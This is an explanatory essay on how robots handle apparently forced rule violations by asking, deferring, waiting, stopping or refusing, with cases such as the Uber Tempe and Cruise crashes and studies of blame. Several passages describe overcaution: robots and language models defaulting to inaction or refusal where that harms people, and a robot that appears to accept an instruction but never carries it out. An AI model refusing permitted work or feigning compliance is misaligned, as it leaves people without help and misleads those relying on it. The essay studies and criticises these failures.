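If the assistant always defers, the user's best policy is to allow the code only when she has version 2.0, for an average of 1. The two do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the old code without asking, since that code can do little harm, and defers only when it has the new code. If the assistant could tell her which version the code suits, she would choose correctly every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. The care robot should therefore tell the supervisor how severe the pain is, how long it has lasted, what the patient has already taken and what he wants.

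A person's competence depends on the question and on when they are asked, as the tired radiologists show. It also suffers when they receive too many requests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people may then start to approve requests by habit, keeping their authority in name but no longer really controlling the outcome. The paper suggests adding some friction, so that the person has to examine a request before approving it. That takes more of their time, so it makes sense only if the robot also sends fewer requests.

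A person needs the authority to decide, even if they meet the other three conditions. The remote assistant could tell the car whether the bus's signals were active, but could not excuse it from the law on school buses. A nurse from another ward may know that the painkiller is safe but have no right to permit it. The robot should use her knowledge and keep trying to reach someone who can give permission. If the only person with authority is exhausted or has ten seconds to decide, the robot can't count on a good decision from them. The hospital can prepare by naming a deputy in advance.

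## Is waiting, stopping or refusing ever a safe answer?

If nobody can take over a decision in time, a robot can still wait, stop or refuse. Doing so avoids the act that would break a norm, but it isn't necessarily neutral, because the robot may have been able to prevent some of the harm that follows.

In *Sophie's Choice*, the guard tells Sophie that if she chooses neither child, both will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this gives her a morally compelling reason to choose. The child she would have named dies either way, and the other lives only if she chooses, so refusing helps neither. But a planner whose only rule was "never select a person to be killed" would classify refusing as allowed.

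Sophie might still refuse because choosing would make her take part in the guard's crime, and some people would rather have no part in it whatever the consequences. This reason doesn't seem to apply to a robot. A better reason for a robot to refuse is that people can predict its behaviour. If a hospital robot unlocks the medicine cabinet whenever somebody threatens a patient, more people will make threats. A rule against giving in could then prevent more harm than it causes, even if it sometimes leads to a worse result. Sophie does not have this reason, because her refusal would not deter the guard.

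If Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, as with the two drowning swimmers, she can meet it by picking one at random. A robot with two equally good options can do the same, but its designer has to make sure that a tie does not stop it from acting. A planner that returns an action only when one option is strictly best will return nothing in a tie, and in a case like Sophie's, doing nothing is the worst option.

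### Waiting to learn something

Waiting can be better than either acting or refusing if the robot will learn something in the meantime. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on a natural area, where the damage is permanent and its extent is uncertain. They showed that when better information is on its way, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call quasi-option value.

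Suppose a robot is considering an act that it can't undo. The act leads to a loss of either 0 or 100, with equal chance, and never acting leads to a loss of 30. If the robot waits until it learns which loss the act would cause, it acts if the loss is 0 and abstains if it is 100.

| What the robot does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Acts now | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| Abstains for good | 30 |
| Learns the truth, then decides | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15, plus the cost of delay |

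Without new information, the robot's best option is to abstain, which carries a loss of 30. Learning the truth halves this loss, so the quasi-option value is 15, and waiting is worthwhile if the delay adds a loss of less than 15. If each minute of delay adds a loss of 2, the robot should wait for an answer that will arrive in seven minutes but not for one that will arrive in eight.

If no information is coming, waiting carries a penalty of 30 plus the delay, which is worse than abstaining at once. The care robot therefore needed a time limit on its calls to the supervisor.

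A check is worth less if it is unreliable. Suppose the robot can run a check that is right 80% of the time. If the result is "harmless", there is a 20% chance of a loss of 100, so acting has an expected loss of 20. If the result is "harmful", the robot abstains, with a loss of 30. The average is 25, compared with 30 for abstaining without a check, so the check is worthwhile only if the loss from the delay is less than 5. At 70% accuracy or below, the check is worthless, because the expected loss from acting on a favourable result is at least as large as the loss from abstaining.

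Waiting is also less valuable if the robot can undo the act. Suppose that reversing a harmful act carries a loss of 10, on top of the loss of 30 from abstaining. Acting at once then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 40 = 20, and the robot should wait only if the loss from delay is less than 5. A robot unsure whether a patient would like the blinds open can open them and close them if he objects.

A robot may be able to reverse a decision to wait, but not the effects of having waited. The care robot can still give the painkiller after withholding it for an hour, but it can't undo the hour the patient spent in pain. A designer who treats only actions as irreversible will therefore build a robot that waits too long.

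### A robot that saved neither person

A robot can also wait when nobody intended it to. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, describes such a case in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014). He and two colleagues built a small robot that could protect a person heading for a hole. A second robot played the person, and the hole was a marked area of the floor.

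The rescuing robot contained a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, calls a consequence engine. Every half second, the simulator predicted what each of about 30 possible next actions would do to the robot and to the person. It scored each outcome from 0 for completely safe to 10 for very dangerous, with 4 for a collision. If the person was equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it chose the action that was least dangerous for the person, even if that meant getting in their way.

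With one person in danger, the robot succeeded in every run. The researchers then added a second person, also heading for the hole, and arranged for the robot to notice both at about the same time. In 33 runs, it saved one person 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, a total of 22 of the 66 people. Winfield says there was clearly time to save one person in the runs where it saved neither, so a robot that chose either person and kept going should have saved at least 33.

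In the videos, the robot started towards one person, detected the other, turned, and lost the time it needed. Winfield explains that the robot could change its decision every half second because the consequence engine ran continuously. He told Create Digital, an engineering magazine, that it recalculated everything from scratch each time. The magazine notes that the robot had no short-term memory, whereas a person might commit to one course of action.

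Suppose the robot can reach either person in three seconds, and both will fall in 4.5 seconds. If it moves towards one for half a second and then turns back, it is back at its starting point after one second. It can do this once and still arrive in time, after four seconds. If it does it twice, it arrives after five seconds and saves nobody, although each false start delays it by only one second.

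The remedy is commitment. The robot stores its current choice and drops it only in one of these cases:

- The person it is helping is safe.
- It can no longer reach that person in time.
- Another option has become better by more than a set margin.

The margin prevents a small change in a predicted path from reversing the robot's course. With Winfield's scores, a designer might require an improvement of at least 2 points before the robot changes course. The robot could still save both people when it had time, because it would be free to help the second person after dealing with the first. But if the margin is too large, the robot will ignore important changes, such as the appearance of a third person who is in greater danger and easier to reach.

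Winfield's team gave the robot no rule about whom to save, partly because they thought ethicists should decide that. However, the robot could have saved one person by picking at random and keeping to its choice. Designers can therefore prevent this kind of failure without first deciding how to rank people.

The same applies to a robot searching for a third option. Once it has started its fallback, it should keep searching only if a new option could still be good enough to justify switching. Otherwise it may carry out half of each plan and achieve neither.

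### When stopping causes harm

Many robots usually respond to trouble by stopping. A stationary robot can't run into anyone, but people can still run into it, and it can be in their way.

In 2010 the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem". A robot moving through a crowd predicts where each person will go, and its uncertainty grows the further ahead it looks. In a dense crowd, the areas where people might be grow to cover every path. The planner then finds no safe movement, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

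For example, two people 1.4 metres apart are walking towards a robot that needs a one-metre gap to pass safely between them. The robot's uncertainty about each person's sideways position grows by 0.1 metres per second, so the gap it can count on shrinks by 0.2 metres per second. The robot will reach them in four seconds, when the guaranteed gap is only 0.6 metres, so it stops. But the two people would probably have moved aside if it had kept coming.

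Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person's path would not be enough. In a sufficiently dense crowd, even a perfect forecast of where people would walk without the robot can leave no gap. People make room for each other, so the planner also has to predict how they will respond to the robot. The robot may then come to rely on people making room, but somebody looking at a phone may not move, so it needs to keep enough distance to stop.

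A robot that freezes can also break norms unrelated to collisions. For example, if a hospital robot carrying urgent blood stops in a busy corridor, it can block the way and deliver the blood late.

SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. An automated car might stop in its lane, pull over or drive on to a car park. Each option still carries some risk, and which carries the least depends on the circumstances.

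In ASME's *The Moral Beauty of a Disobedient Robot*, Scheutz gives the example of a car waiting at a red light with no cross traffic while another car approaches from behind too fast to stop. If the first car obeys the law and stays where it is, the other car will hit it. A human driver who noticed in time would run the light.

Suppose the second car is 22 metres away, travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 7 m/s². It needs about 29 metres to stop, so it hits a stationary car at roughly 35 km/h. If the first car pulls away at 3 m/s² as the second starts braking, the gap never falls below two metres. After two seconds both cars are travelling at the same speed, and the first has moved only six metres. A planner that treats standing at a red light as safe by definition will not evaluate this option.

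Moving can also be more dangerous than staying still. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet (six metres) at about 7 miles per hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. In its recall report to the federal road safety agency, Cruise said that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still.

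Pulling over is sensible after many minor crashes, because a car standing in its lane can cause another one. It was the wrong choice here because the software had missed the woman's position. The action model was adequate, since the car could have stayed where it was.

Designers can allow for such errors by requiring stronger evidence before the car moves. Suppose staying in the lane does 1 unit of harm on average, because of the risk to traffic, and moving with a person under the car does 200. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.5%. After a collision with a pedestrian, a car that no longer detects her can't be that confident, because it might have stopped detecting her when she went under it. It should stay still until somebody has looked. After a collision with a traffic cone, the same calculation would allow it to pull over.

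A general rule to stop or to pull over would therefore be wrong in some cases. During the San Francisco power cut, driverless cars that stopped in the street added to the congestion, and pulling over was better.

### How a robot can refuse

A robot can also refuse an instruction, wholly or in part. Briggs and colleagues discuss Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot called Speedy is sent to fetch selenium from a dangerous place on Mercury. The order to fetch it and the rule to protect itself balance each other, so Speedy circles the selenium without collecting it or coming back. The engineers will die without the selenium, but they never told Speedy that the job was urgent. If Speedy had refused at the start and given its reason, they could have explained how urgent the job was or sent it to another deposit.

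Briggs and colleagues set out five conditions, first proposed by Briggs and Scheutz, that should hold before a robot accepts an instruction. The table lists them with examples, the last two adapted from theirs.

| Condition | Example of a failure | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows how to do it | A nurse asks it to change a dressing, which nobody has taught it | Someone teaches it |
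| It is physically able to do it | The package is too heavy | A stronger robot or a person takes it |
| It can do it now, given its other goals | It is carrying urgent blood | The nurse agrees to wait |
| Its role obliges it to do it | A stranger in the street tells it to follow them | Someone with authority gives the order |
| It would break no norm | A builder wants another plank, and the nearest one is in the neighbour's fence | The neighbour agrees |

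If the robot explains which condition failed, the person knows what would change its answer. In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a person told a small humanoid robot called Nao, which was standing on a desk, to walk forward. It started, detected no support ahead, and said that it couldn't continue. When the person repeated the instruction, it replied that this was unsafe. The person then said, "I will catch you." The robot accepted this and walked forward when told to again.

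IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* notes that this reverses the order of Asimov's second and third laws, because the robot puts its own safety above obedience. The robot also believed the promise without checking it. That may be acceptable when only the robot could fall. But if a visitor tells a care robot "the supervisor has agreed" and the robot gives a painkiller, the patient could be harmed if the visitor lied. The robot should accept an unchecked statement only if the consequences of being wrong would be acceptable.

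A more serious gap, for a robot that seems forced to break a rule, is that the conditions test the instruction but not the refusal. When the care robot's patient asks for a painkiller, the request fails the fifth condition because the robot has no permission to give one. The robot then refuses without considering the patient's pain. To notice a forced violation, it has to apply the fifth condition to refusing as well. If giving the painkiller and refusing both fail, the robot has to compare them or look for another option.

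It can often do this by refusing only part of the request. The care robot could say that it isn't allowed to give the drug without permission, offer to raise the bed, and keep calling the supervisor. A hospital robot asked to deliver a second package by 10:20 could say that it can't arrive before 10:35 and ask whether that is soon enough. These answers are more useful than "no" because the person can accept the offer or find another way to get the rest done. The robot must be able to do what it offers, and it must say clearly which part it is refusing. Otherwise, a patient who hears the offer to raise the bed may believe that help with the pain is coming and not call anyone else.

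Briggs and colleagues also warn against robots that appear to accept an instruction but never carry it out. They think this raises questions about deception and can give people a false idea of what the robot will do. It also removes one of the main benefits of refusing, because someone who expects the robot to help will not look for help elsewhere.

### Do people listen when a robot refuses?

In another experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, people told a Nao robot to knock over towers of soda cans. The robot had just built the red tower and protested when people told it to knock that one down, but it would comply after three repeated requests. If other towers were still standing, nearly everyone responded to the protest by sending the robot to one of those. Between a third and a half of the people who came back to the red tower ended the task before the robot gave in. The result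 was similar when the robot did not look human or protested in text. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiment tested people's reactions, not whether a robot can tell when to refuse.

The wording of a refusal matters too. In an experiment by Briggs and colleagues, 58 people watched videos of a person making a request to a robot while another player was out of the room. The person asked either for a hint about how to win their board game or for the robot to check whether there was money in the absent player's wallet. The robot answered with either a mild question, such as whether the person should be asking this, or a direct rebuke. Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint and liked the robot less after it. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question not harsh enough for the wallet. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot unsure how serious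 a request is should probably choose the milder wording, at least if the aim is for people to keep liking it.

### Published rules for AI assistants

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models, published in January 2026, lists raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation and declining to take part as acceptable ways to disagree. It describes raising concerns before starting a task as preferable, just as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. OpenAI's Model Spec allows an assistant to refuse all or part of a request, but not to do a worse job while pretending to do its best.

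The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping anyone make biological weapons. It notes that these can never conflict, because the assistant can obey them all by refusing. The same reasoning applies to any set of norms of the form "never do X", as long as doing nothing is not itself forbidden. If the designer adds one norm of the form "always do Y", such as "always relieve severe pain", conflict becomes possible because doing nothing now breaks a norm.

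Designers could therefore eliminate forced violations by giving a robot only prohibitions, but a care robot could then leave its patient in pain without breaking any of them. Norms that work only as guard rails have the same problem. Anthropic's document says that refusing never breaks its absolute prohibitions but may conflict with the assistant's other values, and it treats excessive caution as a real drawback.

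A robot's refusal can also differ in its effects from a chat assistant's. If an assistant declines to write an essay, the user can write it or ask somebody else, but a patient may fall if a robot declines to continue while holding them halfway between a bed and a chair. The robot needs to raise any concerns before it lifts the patient, and if a problem appears later, it should put the patient down safely before it refuses anything further.

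### Do people blame robots for doing nothing?

If people excused robots for inaction, designers would have a practical reason to make robots stop whenever they were in doubt. To test whether people do, researchers used the story that later became Lindner and colleagues' Coal Dilemma, with either a repairman or a repair robot at the switch. Switching the train onto the side rail kills one miner and saves four. Participants read what the repairman or robot did and rated how much blame he or it deserved, from 0 to 100.

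*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Scheutz and Malle) summarises an experiment that Malle and others ran in 2015. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reports three more online experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 people. Some versions included a drawing of either a mechanical or a humanlike robot. The third experiment replaced the side rail with a heavy cart dropped onto the track. The table shows average blame in four comparisons from these studies.

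| Comparison | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| 2016, first experiment, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| 2016, third experiment, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 2016, third experiment, mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

In every row, a robot that did nothing got more blame than a human who did nothing, by 4 to 17 points, and a robot that acted got less blame than a human who acted, by 16 to 27 points. People often summarise this research as showing that humans get more blame for acting and robots get more blame for doing nothing. However, robots got more blame for doing nothing than for acting in only two rows, and there by only 5 to 7 points. The main finding may therefore be that people are readier to accept a deadly intervention from a robot than from a human.

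The evidence has several weaknesses. The second 2016 experiment, the largest, did not reproduce the pattern, and its participants blamed every kind of agent more for acting than for not acting. In the first, the pattern disappeared when the story emphasised the single miner who would die. People judged the humanlike robot much as they judged the human, but the difference between the two robots in the first experiment was not statistically significant. Between 23% and 36% of participants rejected the idea of blaming a machine, and many of them gave robots a blame rating of zero, which lowered the robots' averages.

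The way the single miner dies may also matter. Scheutz and Malle tested 199 people with a version in which hitting him slows the train, so his death is the means of saving the other four. People gave an average of 41.6 for acting and 21.5 for doing nothing, whether the agent was a human or a robot. This version also stressed that the four miners could be saved, so the researchers can't be sure which change mattered.

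In 2021 Takanori Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found that people in both Japan and the United States assigned more blame to robots than to humans for failing to intervene.

Later experiments removed inaction as an option. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 people, in which a human or a robot had to choose whom to rescue. People judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent victim of an accident than when it rescued two people who had caused it. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, people preferred the robot to rescue two rather than one. A designer therefore can't avoid criticism simply by programming a robot to save the most people.

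Blame is also a poor guide to what a robot should do. If designers built robots to attract as little blame as possible, a robot might act differently depending on whether it looked human, even though the miners' situation would be the same. The ratings show what people expect, which designers need to know to explain a robot's behaviour. According to ASME, Scheutz's research found that the difference in blame disappears if people hear that the robot struggled with the decision. Explaining a robot's reasoning may therefore change how people see its inaction. But a robot would mislead people if it claimed to have struggled when it had only compared two scores.

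The participants saw only two choices, to sacrifice the miner or to let four people die. They did not judge a robot that first called for help, warned the miner or tried to slow the train, so the results don't show how people would react to a robot that did nothing while it looked for a third option. A robot with a good reason to wait may look as if it has frozen, so it should tell the people nearby what it is waiting for and when it will act.

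A robot that uses a language model to choose its actions may do nothing more often than a person would, and people may blame it more than they would blame a person. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer doing nothing when a choice is morally difficult. The models' answers, unlike people's, also depended on whether a question was framed for a "yes" or a "no". The models were only giving advice in text, not controlling robots. Before using such a model in a robot, a designer could give it the same dilemma twice, with stopping described once as an action and once as the absence of one, and check that the answer stays the same.

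## When do these moves solve the problem, and when do they only shift responsibility?

Suppose the care robot calls its supervisor for five minutes, gets no answer and then gives the painkiller. The attempted calls in its log will look better than no calls, but the patient was in pain for five more minutes and faced the same risk from the drug.

In the earlier calculation, each minute of pain counted as 1, and giving medicine without permission added a penalty of 5. The patient bears the pain and the danger from the drug, but not the penalty, so the table also shows the results without the penalty.

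| What the robot does | Expected loss with the penalty | Expected harm to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the drug at once | 25 | 20 |
| Calls and gets an answer after 5 minutes | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Calls for 5 minutes, gets no answer, gives the drug | 30 | 25 |

With the penalty included, calling is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer is above 26%. Counting only harm to the patient, the chance must be above 34%. At 30%, the robot will call because doing so lowers its expected loss from 25 to 24.2, even though it raises the patient's expected harm from 20 to 20.7. The gap between the thresholds grows with the penalty. With a penalty of 20, the robot will call whenever the chance of an answer is above about 15%.

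### Who gets the blame, and who feels responsible?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame in a similar way, even if they had little control, and so protect the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them into shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the accident.

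In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the automation passed primary control to the pilots. They never recovered from the stall that followed, and all 228 people on board died. Elish thinks the pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover, but notes that years of monitoring an autopilot had left the junior pilots with little practice at flying by hand. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. An autopilot can therefore meet the standard even when it hands over a problem the pilot is poorly prepared to solve.

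Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a different failure, which she calls a moral buffer. An interface can distance people so much from the effects of their decisions that they feel less responsible for them. Her medical example is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only as an aid, but exhausted staff may come to follow it by default, and a doctor could then say that the computer turned off the life support.

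The same design can create both a moral buffer and a moral crumple zone. Cummings reports that operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system during the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Operators who can do little more than let the computer proceed may feel that the decision was hardly theirs, yet an inquiry can still hold them responsible for not using the veto.

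A robot that asks for permission can put people in the same position. Elish mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal for a car that would change lanes by itself once the driver approved by clicking the turn signal. The click is a safeguard if the driver checks the mirror first, but a driver who clicks by habit takes on responsibility for the lane change without making it any safer.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

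On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel while software drove the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
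|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and ignored her earlier movements after each switch |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and held back its response for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |
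| 0.02 | The driver began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Uber had added the one-second pause so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms and the driver could take over if the danger was real. When the pause ended, the car still didn't brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if that would prevent the crash altogether.

The alert came too late to help much. Even if the driver had braked fully the instant it sounded, the car would have slowed by only about 4 miles per hour. The pause mattered more, because if the car had braked as hard as Uber's software allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had worked at once, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 miles per hour instead of 39.

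Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later ran its own simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The driver was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent it. They gave the probable cause as her failure to watch either the road or the automated driving system. They also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop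 watching a machine that seldom fails. About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, and supervisors rarely looked at the in-car footage of drivers.

The NTSB does not assign blame, so that fell to prosecutors and courts. In March 2019 Sheila Polk (2019), a county attorney who took the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation at a hearing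 on 28 July (Maricopa County Superior Court, *Sentencing Order*, 2023).

12News reported that the defence said at the hearing that responsibility involved "everybody here", including the state government, Uber, the driver and Herzberg. In a statement, the county attorney held the driver responsible for operating the vehicle. 12News also reported that the driver had less than a second to react, which is close to the time she had left once she looked up. People will probably blame the car if they hear only "less than a second" and the driver if they hear only "two to four seconds".

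The crash fits Elish's idea only in part. The driver had some control and didn't use it, so it's fair to give her some of the blame. But Uber relied on her to do something that people do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed her lapse, and designed a warning that nobody could have acted on. Only the driver was convicted of a crime. Criminal law may have had good reasons to treat her and Uber differently, but a company can bear moral responsibility even when a prosecutor finds that it committed no crime.

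### Experiments on delegation and blame

In 2012 the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher published an experiment on whether people can shift blame by delegating. The first of four players could give everyone 5 points, or choose an unfair split that gave the first and second players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could also delegate this choice to the second. One of the other two players could then pay to reduce anyone else's earnings. When the second player was given the choice and picked the unfair split, the punishment fell mostly on that player, and the first player largely escaped it. People also delegated more when punishment was possible.

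The second decision-maker in this game could have chosen the fair split, so it is reasonable to blame that person. But when a robot that seems forced to break a rule passes the decision to a supervisor, every option she has may break a rule too. If blame shifts to her as easily as it did in the game, she will be blamed for a conflict that someone else's design created.

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that people behave less honestly when they delegate to software. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, and about 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting by giving software a general goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, no more than about 16% were honest. They could get a dishonest result this way without asking for a lie. A manager who tells a care robot to "keep residents comfortable"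 could similarly benefit from broken rules without having ordered anyone to break them.

Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, tested something closer to a robot that leaves a moral decision to a person. They recruited 555 people and used the story of the runaway mine train. A repairman asks a human or robot assistant whether to switch the train, then makes the decision. Participants rated how much blame the assistant deserved for the advice, from 0 to 10.

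| Advice | Human assistant | Robot assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the train | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Do not switch the train | 3.4 | 5.3 |

The evidence for a difference in blame between the human and robot assistants was strong when the assistant advised against switching and inconclusive when it advised switching. A robot therefore doesn't escape blame just because a person makes the final decision. But the researchers excluded 38.9% of the people who read about a robot because they rejected the idea of blaming one. They excluded another 18% of the whole sample, who thought giving advice deserved no blame or divided the blame between the assistant and the repairman. Participants also did not rate the repairman, so the experiment cannot show whether the robot's advice made people blame him less.

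### Five tests of a real way out

Asking, deferring, waiting and refusing can all resolve a conflict, or merely move the blame for it. Five questions help to tell the difference.

1. **Does the person have the time, information, competence and authority to decide?** If any of these is missing, the robot gets somebody's name on the decision without getting a sound judgement.
2. **Can the person's answer change what happens?** If the robot would do the same thing whatever the answer, it has no reason to ask.
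3. **Is the situation while the robot waits no worse than if it had acted?** The harm that builds up during the wait must stay below the expected harm of acting at once. For the care robot's patient, 20 minutes of pain equals the expected harm of the dose, so the robot should not wait longer than that in the hope of an answer.
4. **Did someone accept the role beforehand?** People who know that decisions will come to them can prepare, ask for better information or decline the job. A robot may still ask a passer-by for help in an emergency, but the passer-by should not carry the blame if things go wrong.
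5. **Do the people affected fare no worse than they would under the robot's fallback?** This calculation has to include the chance that nobody answers.

The third and fifth tests can give different results. When a Waymo car stopped at a school bus and asked a remote assistant about the bus's signals, the wait was safe, but the assistant's wrong answer led the car to drive past the children. Staying stopped would have been better.

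The fourth test works best if the role belongs to a particular person. Cummings cites research showing that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group, and suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. However, the NTSB concluded that Uber's cars were less safe after the company removed the second operator. Uber later brought back the second person and made the one in the driver's seat responsible only for watching the road and taking over. This puts a second observer in the test car while keeping it clear who should brake.

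A robot may have to make a move that fails one of the tests because every alternative is worse. It should then record that it broke a norm rather than log the conflict as resolved.

### Applying the tests

| Test | Supervisor may not answer | Permission agreed in advance | Take-over request one second before a crash | Robot refuses and leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, information, competence, authority | Only if she answers | Yes, if she checked the patient's prescriptions | No, the driver has no time | No, the patient cannot authorise the drug |
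| Answer can change what happens | Only if she answers | Yes | No | No |
| Waiting is no worse than acting | Yes, for up to 20 minutes | No wait | No | No, after 20 minutes |
| Someone accepted the role | Yes | Yes | On paper, perhaps | No |
| People affected fare no worse | Only if the chance of an answer is above 34% | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the supervisor checks the patient's prescriptions before going off duty and decides whether the robot may give one painkiller overnight. There is a 10% chance that she finds the drug unsafe for him and forbids it, and he may then have to wait an hour for a nurse. If her check is reliable, his expected harm is 0.1 × 60 = 6, compared with 20 if the robot gives the drug on its own judgement. The robot also breaks no rule, because she made the decision in advance, when there was time to think.

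If she instead signs the same permission for two hundred patients without looking at their records, the robot gives the drug at once, and the patient's expected harm is 20, the same as without her signature. Her signature removes only the penalty for breaking the rule. The permission fails the first test because she did not have the information, and if the drug harms a patient, she will have authorised it.

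*Feats without Heroes* (2016) describes a version in which the facts are clear but no one present has the authority to act. A physician tells the robot that an early dose would not hurt the patient, but authorises neither the robot nor the nurse on duty to give one. She then leaves for two hours because of a family emergency. In the units above, waiting for her does 120 units of harm, while the penalty for giving the dose is 5. Asking the nurse for an opinion doesn't help, because the robot already knows that the dose is harmless. If the robot passes the decision to the nurse, the nurse has to break the rule instead. The physician could have prevented this by adding one sentence of permission before she left.

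The take-over request fails more clearly. A driver who has been reading may need eight seconds to take control. At 50 km/h, an obstacle one second away is 13.9 metres ahead, and with the brakes from the earlier driving example the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. If it brakes as it sounds the alarm, it just manages to stop in time. If it gives up control first, it will probably hit the obstacle at full speed. At 60 km/h it can't stop in time, but braking would reduce the impact speed to about 24 km/h. The car should therefore brake and warn the driver at the same time. The driver may have signed an agreement to act as backup, but nobody can meaningfully accept an impossible task.

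If the care robot refuses to give the painkiller and leaves the room, nobody has taken over the decision. The patient is largely immobile and can't authorise the dose. He may be in pain for an hour before the nurse arrives, and the expected harm of that wait is three times that of the dose. If the robot instead stays, explains its refusal and calls a night nurse who has agreed to take such calls and will arrive in ten minutes, the expected harm is about 10 and the refusal passes.

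### When shifting the decision is right

The fifth test needs an exception for people who have the right to decide. A patient who refuses a painkiller may end up in more pain than if the robot had ignored him. A ward manager who decides which of two urgent packages should wait will leave one ward worse off, and it may not be the ward the robot would have chosen. In these cases the purpose of the handover is to move responsibility to the person, so the robot should compare only the harm done by the handover itself, such as delay or confusion, and leave the decision to them.

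In 2022 the philosopher John Danaher defended shifting responsibility in the other direction, from people to machines. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Some choices are tragic, because competing moral considerations cannot all be satisfied.
2. Making such a choice places a real burden on the person who makes it.
3. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by delegating it to someone else, or by making it and living with the result. Each of these has costs.
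4. If they delegate it to another person, that person takes on the burden. A machine does not suffer from it.
5. So it can sometimes be good to let a machine choose, even if nobody is then fully responsible for the outcome.

His argument is a useful warning against asking too often. Suppose a robot can rescue only one of two trapped children while their father watches. If the children are in equal danger and the robot has no reason to prefer either, asking the father to choose would not improve the rescue, and he would have to live with his choice. The robot should pick a child at random and continue the rescue.

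But Cummings worries about the same relief that Danaher welcomes. A doctor who feels nothing when a computer recommends ending treatment may not notice that the recommendation is wrong for this patient. APACHE, for example, predicts outcomes well for groups of patients but can still be wrong about an individual. Agonising further can't produce a better answer to a genuine dilemma, but when the dilemma is only apparent, discomfort may prompt a person to look for another treatment or question the prediction. People often can't tell at first which kind of dilemma they face, so it seems better for a machine to relieve them of the choice only after they or the machine have searched for a third option.

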